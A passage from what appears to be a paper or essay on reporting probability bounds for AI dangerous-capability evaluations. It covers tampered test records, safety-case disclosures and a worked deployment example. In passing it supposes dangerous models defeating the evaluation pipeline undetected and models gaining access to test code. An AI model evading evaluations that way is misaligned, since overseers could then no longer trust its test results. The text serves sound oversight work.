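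The theory covers providers who mix models strategically, and assumes the evidence is genuine. It could be extended to tampering by enlarging the prohibited set to include any record that a non-compliant system could produce if a share λ of its results were falsified. The enlarged set is still convex. If violations must stay below 1% and λ is 0.66%, a provider would have to show a recorded rate below 0.34%. Once λ reaches 1%, even a record with no violations could come from a non-compliant system, so no provider can qualify. A regulator who relies on test records therefore needs a bound on λ that is below the violation limit it enforces.

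### What to report

Developers increasingly have to explain their deployment decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks require companies to give their reasons in model reports, and warns that safety cases may create a false sense of safety because they can't rule out unknown risks. Reporting a single upper probability without explaining its assumptions encourages that false sense of safety.

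The first step is to identify the decision the bound will inform. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, they couldn't tell whether it had informed the deployment of Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. It also didn't specify whether the assessed system included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" might extend to Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Each of these details affects how bad a wrong decision would be, and therefore the limit against which a reader should compare the bound.

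The developer should then report the base model's answer, the set of distributions and why it fits the pipeline, the evidence for its radius, and the whole range of probabilities that results. Watson and Holmes suggest plotting the range of expected loss for each option against the size of the set, and looking for the point where the preferred option could change. Readers who would choose a different radius can then use the plot to see what they would conclude. The developer should give the radius in units that somebody can check. In the running example, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the posterior breaks the 1% limit at a radius of 0.007 nats, which is correct but much less informative to most readers than "66 false records in 10,000".

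For the running example, a developer might write:

> The model passed. With a 10% prior, the probability that it has the capability is 0.23% if the pipeline is sound. Our limit is 1%, because we judge that the harm from deploying a dangerous model would be 100 times the benefit of deployment. We can't claim to be within that limit if more than 6.8% of dangerous models could defeat the pipeline undetected. With a 20% prior, that threshold falls to 1.9%. Our auditors caught all 43 compromises we planted, but we have no evidence about kinds we did not think to plant.

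The report also needs to state what would invalidate the bound. Barrett and colleagues point out that the DeepMind case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and that developers are actively trying to build some of them, such as situational awareness. They recommend stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument. For a bound of this kind, the invalidating events would include a new version of the model, better elicitation, a changed passing threshold, a model gaining access to the test code, and any real compromise that the auditors had missed.
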